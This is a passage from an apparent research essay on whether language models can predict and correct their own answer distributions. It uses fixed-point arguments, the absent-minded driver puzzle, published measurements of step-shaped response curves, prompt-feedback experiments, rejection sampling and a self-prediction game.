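Agent 1's behaviour changes gradually with the forecast, while Agent 2's jumps. If $f$ is continuous on the interval from 0 to 1, a self-consistent forecast must exist. The difference $f(s) - s$ can't be negative at $s = 0$, because $f(0)$ is a probability, and it can't be positive at $s = 1$, because $f(1)$ is at most 1. A continuous function that starts at or above zero and ends at or below zero must equal zero somewhere on the interval. At that point $f(s) = s$, so the forecast is self-consistent. For Agent 2, the difference jumps from about 0.5 to −0.5 without passing through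 zero.

With three or more options, the forecast is a distribution, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same guarantee as long as the agent's distribution changes continuously with the announced one. Simon used this theorem for election forecasts. One objection to his proof is that votes come in whole numbers, so vote shares can't change continuously. If 1,000 voters each change sides at a different forecast, the share moves in steps of 0.1 percentage points and some forecast will be within about 0.05 points of the result, so the objection matters little. But if 200 of them change sides at the same forecast, the share jumps by 20 points and the best forecast could be off by 10.

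Continuity guarantees a self-consistent forecast, but an agent whose behaviour is discontinuous can have one too. An agent that always chooses A when $s$ is at least 0.5, and never chooses A when $s$ is lower, has two self-consistent forecasts, 0 and 1. If an agent follows any forecast by choosing A with probability $s$, every forecast is self-consistent. A model may behave this way when it forecasts and acts in the same conversation.

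Economists have reached different conclusions about how often a public prediction can be correct when it affects the outcome. In *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986), Grunberg argued that in most cases where public predictions defeat themselves, at least one correct prediction exists in principle. Jordan had earlier found that for markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data, even in economies that are otherwise well behaved.

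*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) connects this problem with the debate about deliberation. It suggests that it won't always be possible to predict what a free agent will do, even with full information about the agent and its situation, and even if the agent never chooses at random. Its example is Bob, who defies any prediction he is shown. An observer can still predict Bob's choice correctly, but only by keeping the prediction from him. If Bob makes the prediction himself, he sees it and so defies it. This is a much narrower reason than Spohn's or Levi's why some agents can't forecast a choice they are still making, and it depends on how the agent reacts to its own forecast.

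A language model can avoid the second problem, though Bob can't, because one instance can make the forecast in a separate context and the instance that makes the choice never has to see it. The forecast may still be wrong, but it can't change the answer it predicts. A forecast meant for correction, however, has to influence the choice. If someone tells gpt-4o, "With this instruction, you answer A every time," the new prompt may produce a different mix of answers, and the forecast may then be false for the prompt that contains it. The mix also might not change gradually with the stated number, since "49%" and "50%" are different pieces of text and a model could respond to them very differently. Having a program adjust the instruction based on a hidden forecast doesn't fully solve this, because the forecast was for the old instruction and the model will be answering a new one.

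## Whether knowing the gap would let a model correct it

Correcting an execution error matters only if a mix of answers does better than any single answer. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, 1997) describes a simple case, the puzzle of the absent-minded driver.

The driver is going home on a road with two exits that look the same. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. At each exit, the driver can't remember whether he has already passed one, so he has to follow the same rule at both. If he continues with probability $p$, he leaves at the second exit with probability $p(1-p)$ and passes both with probability $p^2$. His expected payoff is

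$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2$$

The best plan is to continue with probability 2/3, which yields 1.33. Always continuing yields 1, and always leaving yields 0.

A developer can put a language model in the driver's position by sending the same prompt to two separate instances and applying their answers to the two exits. A model that always gives the same answer earns at most 1, a quarter less than the best mix. The cost of smaller errors is easier to see if the payoff is written as

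$$\tfrac{4}{3} - 3\left(p - \tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2$$

The loss is three times the square of the execution error. An error of 0.05 gives a loss of less than 0.01, so it is hardly worth correcting, while a complete collapse onto "continue" gives a loss of 0.33.

### Aiming off target

A model's *response curve* gives the frequency it produces for each probability in its instructions. Suppose the curve squares the odds. A model told to continue with probability 2/3, or odds of 2 to 1, then continues with odds of 4 to 1, or 80% of the time, and its payoff is 1.28. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would have this effect on a one-token answer that was otherwise well calibrated. If the model can predict its curve, it can aim for odds of √2 to 1, a probability of 0.586. Squaring those odds gives 2 to 1, which restores the payoff to 1.33.

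A single forecast isn't enough to find that aim. If the model knows only that aiming for 0.667 produces 0.80, it might subtract the excess of 0.133 and aim for 0.533. That earns 1.30, which is better than before, but it produces 0.566, which is too low. To hit the target in one correction, the model needs to know what other aims would produce, including ones it has never tried.

The model could also be wrong about the shape of the curve. The table shows what happens if the model aims for 0.586 because it assumes its odds are squared, when the real distortion may be different.

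| Real effect on the odds | Frequency and payoff when aiming for 0.667 | Frequency and payoff when aiming for 0.586 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.667, earns 1.33 | 0.586, earns 1.31 |
| Squared | 0.800, earns 1.28 | 0.667, earns 1.33 |
| Cubed | 0.889, earns 1.19 | 0.739, earns 1.32 |
| Square root | 0.586, earns 1.31 | 0.543, earns 1.29 |
| Step at 50% | 1, earns 1 | 1, earns 1 |

The correction still helps if the distortion is stronger than the model estimates. It does only slight harm if there is no distortion or if the curve flattens the odds instead, because the payoff changes little near its peak.

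In the last row, the curve is a step, so the model never continues when the aim is below 50% and always continues when it is above. No aim makes it continue with probability 2/3, and a perfect self-forecast would only show that each available aim gives a probability of 0 or 1.

Even when such a forecast can't help correct the mix, it could still change which plan is worth choosing. If the driver could sleep at the bar for a payoff of 1.2, a driver who can mix should set off, because he can expect 1.33. A driver who knows he will always continue should stay, because the drive would earn him only 1.

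### Measured curves

Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, measured response curves directly. They asked a model to answer "1" with probability $p$ and "0" otherwise, made 100 separate calls for each value of $p$, and counted the 1s. When asked for a probability of 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in 2 of 100 calls. Its curve was close to a step at 50%, and raising the temperature to the maximum of 2 made essentially no difference. The other seven models they tested also had step-shaped curves.

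The steps were very steep. When 11 pairs of words replaced the digits and the prompt asked for a 50/50 split, Gemini clearly favored some words. It chose "sun" over "moon" 98% of the time, and it tended to choose whichever word came first. But when the prompt gave the first word a probability of 49%, Gemini never chose that word in any pair.

A very steep curve might still leave a narrow range of usable aims. Suppose an instruction of 49% produces the answer at most 3% of the time. If the curve raised the odds to a power, that power would have to be at least 87, and an aim of about 50.2% would produce the answer 2/3 of the time. The model's estimate of its curve would have to be accurate to a fraction of a percentage point, and any small change to the prompt could move the right aim.

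At exactly 50%, the choice of words decides the outcome. In principle, a model could look for two labels that give it a 67/33 split and use them for "continue" and "leave". Accurate predictions of its own output distribution would be very useful for this, but the model would have to make them for many possible wordings.

A step function doesn't fit every model and task. On Jang and colleagues' 70/30 target, Llama 3.3 70B gave the likelier answer 83% of the time, almost exactly what squaring the odds would give. Aiming off target might correct a distortion of that kind, but squaring can't explain why the model gave one answer 95% of the time on a 50/50 target, since squaring even odds leaves them even. The distortion apparently depends on the wording or the options, so a correction fitted to one prompt might fail on another. gpt-5.4 gave the likelier answer 77% of the time on the 70/30 target,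 which also suggests a gentler curve than a step, but one point isn't enough to determine the curve's shape.

With three options, the curves became harder to predict. Yang and Zhang fixed the probability of "1" at 40% and varied the probability of "2", leaving the rest to "0". When the target was 50% for "0", 40% for "1" and 10% for "2", the frequency of "0" ranged from 0% to 100% across five models. A model that assumed it always gives the most likely answer would forecast its output correctly only if it were one of the models that do this. Because the models differ so much, this target would be a good test of self-forecasting.

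Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, found further departures from a step when the random choice was part of a writing task. In each of 1,000 separate calls per model, they asked for a description of a person in a coat, with set probabilities for gender, ethnicity and other attributes. GPT-4o described men 75% of the time. The target was 49.5%, so a step would have produced women. It described Asian people 33.5% of the time (target 6.5%) and never described Hispanic people (target 20%). Llama 4 Scout described women 97% of the time (target 50.5%).

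The same study asked models to write medical exam questions and place the correct answer at A, B, C or D with equal probability. GPT-4o put it at B in 46.8% of questions and at D in 5.5%. A student who noticed this could do better than chance without knowing any medicine.

### When the model works out the mix itself

The prompts in these tests stated the probabilities, but Yang and Zhang also gave five models problems where the models had to work out the probabilities themselves. In one, a fragment of genetic material matches two genes equally well. Another 1,000 fragments have matched only gene A and 1,500 only gene B, and the model has to assign the ambiguous fragment so that the final totals reflect the genes' true activity. The models correctly concluded that they should answer A 40% of the time, but they almost never answered A.

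A second problem was a version of matching pennies. The model wins $1.50 if both players choose heads and $1 if both choose tails. If they differ, it loses $1.50 for choosing heads and $1 for choosing tails. Against an opponent who knows its strategy, the model does best by choosing heads 40% of the time, for an average payoff of zero. A model that turns this 40% into 0% always plays tails, so an informed opponent can take $1 from it in every game. As the payoffs varied, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 had step-shaped curves. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 had irregular curves that were neither steps nor correct.

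In a similar game about a startup and a larger rival, the models often didn't calculate a mix. In the published example, Gemini 2.5 Pro tries to guess what the rival will do, then what the rival will expect, and settles on a luxury product. Knowing its response curve wouldn't help here, because the model never arrives at an intended distribution to correct.

### Telling a model about its bias

An experiment by Jang and colleagues comes closer to testing whether knowledge of the gap is enough. They tried seven changes to the prompt on gpt-4o, and some of these supplied the information that a good self-forecast would contain:

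- **Verbatim feedback** reports the model's measured frequencies (for example, that it gave the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs), adds "This is far from the target", and tells the model to match the target instead.
- **Apology** has the user apologize for unclear earlier instructions and restate the target.
- **Third person** reports the measured behaviour and the target as facts about "the assistant".
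- **Naming the bias** describes mode collapse, the habit of giving one answer, and instructs the model to counteract it.
- **Examples** shows 20 shuffled draws in the right proportions.
- **Silent reasoning** lists four steps, including simulating a draw, and ends "Apply the steps above silently and respond with only the result."
- **Written algorithm** has the model write a random number and convert it to an answer.

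The table gives the total variation distance from each target. The last two targets are the probabilities of the answers 1 to 5, in percent.

| Prompt | Equal chances, 1 to 5 | Fair coin | 70/30 | 40/10/0/10/40 | 50/20/10/10/10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Verbatim feedback | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Apology | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
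| Third person | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Naming the bias | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Examples | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Silent reasoning | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Written algorithm | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

Verbatim feedback gives the model its actual distribution under the plain prompt, which is more than any model in the earlier experiments could forecast, but it reduced the average error by only about a tenth. The error fell on the coin and the equal-chances target and didn't change on the other three targets. An apology containing no information about the model's behaviour reduced the average error almost as much.

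Naming the bias had a stronger effect, lowering the error on the 70/30 target to 0.13 but raising it on the 40/10/0/10/40 target to 0.78. An error that large means the model gave 1 or 5 in at most 22% of calls, when those two answers should have made up 80%. The instruction to counteract a favorite seems to have pushed the model away from the answers it should have given most often and toward ones it should have given rarely or never.

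The same thing happens when the prompt forbids a favorite. gpt-4o followed every such ban but switched to a new favorite. It replaced 42 with 37, and when the prompt ruled out 7 as a number from 1 to 10, it picked 3 in 71% of calls. Its answers spread out much only for letters, where K, the new favorite after G was banned, came up in 15.5% of calls. So the model can reduce the frequency of a named answer to zero, but a correction usually needs to reduce it by a specific amount.

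Telling a model about its bias mostly fails, perhaps because separate instances all receive the same feedback and compute the same probabilities. If 200 instances all answer A and the target is 70/30, 60 of them should switch to B, but whatever makes one switch will tend to make them all switch. Their answers can differ only through the random draw of each token, which requires probabilities that aren't close to 0 or 1. Arabi and colleagues' training could succeed because it changed those probabilities directly.

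These results don't rule out correcting the gap by aiming off target, because none of the prompts described a response curve or suggested a different aim. They also cover only gpt-4o. A model with a gentler response curve might use the same feedback better, which is worth testing on gpt-5.4. Even then, adding the feedback changes the prompt, so the correction might need several rounds to reach a fixed point.

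### Seeing earlier draws

Models do much better when they can see what they have already answered. Yang and Zhang asked for two draws in one response. At a target of 49%, the first draw was nearly always 0, as before, but the second was nearly always 1. Just above 50%, the pattern reversed.

Neither draw is random. Once the list contains a 0, one next answer would bring it closest to 49%. A model that is bad at choosing at random but good at finding the best answer can therefore get the proportions right by correcting each draw with the next.

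To measure the improvement, Yang and Zhang took the area between the response curve and the diagonal and scaled it so that a perfect step scores 1 and a perfect sampler scores 0. Gemini's first draw of two scored 0.96. The average over both draws scored 0.50, over three draws 0.25, and over ten draws 0.14.

However, the lists are too regular. With a target of 15% and ten draws, a fair sampler would produce exactly one "1" in 35% of lists and none in 20%. Most of the models produced exactly one far more often than that, but Qwen 3 produced none in 98.8% of its lists.

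Asking for ten random answers and using only the last didn't work well, because the ninth and tenth draws, taken on their own, were still far from the target. Yang and Zhang doubt that picking one of the ten at random would help, since the lists vary too little, but that objection seems mistaken if the user takes only one answer from each list. The chance of getting a "1" is then the average frequency over the ten positions, which was close to the target for Gemini. The drawback is that something outside the model has to make the random pick, and it could have made the original choice instead.

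Zhao and colleagues compared the two situations on a larger scale by asking 11 models for 1,000 draws from each of 15 distributions, once in a single response and once in 1,000 separate calls. A model passed a distribution if a statistical test could not distinguish its draws from the target. In single responses, the median model passed 7% of the distributions and the best passed 40%. In separate calls, ten models passed none, and the other passed only one, a coin that lands on 1 with probability 0.7.

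With 1,000 draws, even a modest error fails the test, so the size of the errors is more informative than whether a model passes. For that coin, eight of the 11 models were off by about 0.3 in separate calls, the same error as always answering 1. In a single response, no model was off by more than 0.16. The tests also ignore the order of the draws, so a list can pass even if each draw depends heavily on the previous ones.

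Zhao and colleagues varied the number of draws from 50 to 2,000 for two models. When the draws were listed in a single response, the error fell at first, then rose again in the longest lists. The researchers attribute the fall to self-correction and the rise to accumulating drift. Drift can't be the whole explanation, because the error also rose slightly in separate calls, where there are no earlier draws to drift from.

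### Recognizing bias in a record

A model can use a record of its outputs to correct them only if it can tell when the record doesn't match the intended distribution. *Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) tested this by showing Llama 3.1 70B sets of 100 coin flips and asking whether each set came from a coin with a stated probability of landing on 1. For flips generated by ordinary code, the model usually rejected wrong probabilities but sometimes rejected correct ones too.

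Xiao and colleagues then repeated the test with flips that Llama had generated. Llama was now much more likely to reject the probability given in its own instructions, except for coins that always land the same way, and it often accepted a higher one. They count this as a drop in accuracy, but Llama's answers were arguably right, because its draws did contain too many 1s. Llama can therefore identify roughly how its output is wrong when it is given that output.

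Any competent reader of 100 flips could reach the same verdict, so the task doesn't require self-knowledge. The ability doesn't help before the flips exist. A record is valuable because it turns a question about the model's own tendencies into an ordinary question about data.

### Why separate instances lose this help

An instance that answers in its own context has no record of other instances' answers to check, even if it would immediately recognize too many As in a list. A general warning about past behaviour is a poor substitute, because an instance can't tell from it whether it should be one of those that switch answers.

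In some applications, a developer can supply the missing record. Someone simulating a survey could run the calls one after another and show each instance a running tally of the earlier answers. The total should then be about right, but the answers would no longer be independent and the calls couldn't run at the same time.

A record would solve the absent-minded driver's problem. If he knew whether he had already passed an exit, he would continue at the first and leave at the second, earning 4 every time. Without a record, the best he can do is 1.33 on average. In a game against an informed opponent, however, using a record to compensate for earlier choices creates a problem, because the choices have the right average but the opponent can predict the next one.

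### Accepting or rejecting proposed answers

Xiao and colleagues reduced the error in separate calls by adapting *rejection sampling*, a standard method for turning draws from an easy distribution into draws from a harder one. An ordinary program flips a fair coin and shows the model the result and the target probability. The model then accepts or rejects the result. After each rejection, the program flips again and makes a new call, until the model accepts a result.

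For a target of 2/3 "continue", the model should accept every proposal to continue and half the proposals to leave. Of every 100 proposals, it would then accept 50 to continue and 25 to leave, which is the right ratio. In general, if $p$ is the target probability of an answer $x$ and $q$ is the probability that the program proposes it, the model should accept it with probability

$$A(x) = \frac{p}{Mq}$$

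where $M$ is the largest value of $p/q$ for any answer. This makes the acceptance probability exactly 1 for the answer that the program proposes too rarely.

This should help even though accepting half the proposals to leave is itself a random choice, because the model makes that choice only when the program proposes leaving. If it accepts 60% of those proposals instead of 50%, the final frequency of "continue" is 0.625, so an error of 0.10 in the acceptance rate becomes an error of about 0.04 in that frequency.

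The method limits the error even if a model's acceptance rate is a step function, meaning that it accepts every proposal it should accept more than half the time and rejects all others. For targets between 1/3 and 2/3, the model would accept everything and reproduce the program's 50/50 split. For more extreme targets, it would still always give the same answer.

Xiao and colleagues tested 101 target probabilities from 0 to 1, with 100 accepted draws for each, and added up the absolute errors. A perfect step would score about 25, and the collapse just described would score about 14. A perfect sampler would score about 3 because of chance variation in 100 draws. Averaged over four ways of stating the target, Llama 3.1 70B scored 19.8 when it drew the answers itself and 6.1 with rejection sampling. Rejection sampling also reduced the error for the other three models, usually by more than half.

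Part of the gain came from the wording. With the proposal fixed at 1, so that the program supplied no randomness, Llama's accept-or-reject decisions scored 11.9, which is better than direct sampling but well short of the full method. Llama's reasoning often left $M$ out of the acceptance probability. When the researchers told it to include $M$, its arithmetic improved, but its score with the fixed proposal worsened to 18.5. The full method also did slightly worse, at 7.4. As in the gene problem, working out the correct probability didn't help the model act on it.

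Longer reasoning did not reliably improve direct sampling either. In one example with a target of 75%, Llama divided the numbers from 0 to 1 into two ranges, wrote that it had no random number generator, and then wrote that it would make "a fair and transparent decision" to choose a number in the larger range.

To explain the rest of the gain, Xiao and colleagues calculated when rejection sampling has a smaller worst-case error than direct sampling, assuming the model's random choices are off by at most $c$ in both methods. With fair-coin proposals, rejection sampling has the smaller error for a target of 2/3 when $c < 0.5$. For a target of 90%, it does so only when $c < 0.11$, because the result then depends mostly on the model rejecting unwanted proposals. The advantage is largest when the target is close to the distribution of the program's proposals.

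The method therefore depends on randomness from outside the model. A program that can flip a fair coin could also draw from the target directly, and Xiao and colleagues agree that this is the efficient solution when such a tool is available. Yang and Zhang report, without giving data, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 produce the right frequencies when a user asks them to write and run code. Xiao and colleagues are more interested in whether a model can carry out a random procedure in words, such as in systems that don't allow tools. Their method only partly answers that question, because the model still has to be given the proposals.

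### Avoiding an answer the model can't see

To correct itself without a record of its earlier answers, a model would have to work out what it would have said and then do something else. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) tests a version of this with the *Second Chance Game*. A model first answers a set of hard questions. In a new context, it sees one of them again without its earlier answer, along with the message "Your answer was incorrect. Choose a different answer." The message appears whether or not the answer was right. To follow the instruction, the model has to predict the missing answer and avoid it.

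Models sometimes change their answers just because the prompt is different, so as a control, Ackerman told the model that its response was lost in transmission and asked it to choose again. The score is the increase in changed answers from the control to the game, as a share of the largest possible increase. If a model changes 20% of its answers in the control and 60% in the game, it scores (60 − 20)/(100 − 20), or 50%.

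Many of the models scored above zero, but even the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. Ackerman then checked whether the successful models were using strategies that don't involve self-prediction. A model that picked at random would do no better than chance on questions it had originally answered wrong. A model that chose implausible answers wouldn't favor its original second choice, and a model that added noise would spread its probability over more options. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed all three checks on both sets of multiple-choice questions.

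These checks don't exclude the possibility that the word "incorrect" leads a model to assume the obvious answer is wrong and choose the next most likely one, regardless of who gave the incorrect answer. A version of Blandfort and Pawar's generic-subject control would test this by telling the model that another AI system had answered the question incorrectly. If the model avoided its own first choice just as often, that would show that it can avoid its most likely answer, but not that it treats that answer as its own.

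The models were also more likely to change answers when their initial confidence was low. This makes the ability less useful for correcting a collapse, where the model gives one answer with near certainty. GPT-4o passed Ackerman's checks but still gave the same answer in all 200 calls on the 70/30 target. It may have some ability to predict an answer and avoid it, but giving that answer 70% of the time is a different skill.

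Even if a model played the Second Chance Game perfectly, its instances would not produce a mix of actions. If every instance predicts "continue" and avoids it, every instance leaves at the first exit, and the driver's payoff falls from 1 to 0. To do better, the instances need something that makes them act differently. A developer could do this by putting a fresh random number in each prompt, with the rule "continue if the number is below 0.667". On the 70/30 target, gpt-4o could apply such a rule and failed only because it had to make up the numbers itself.
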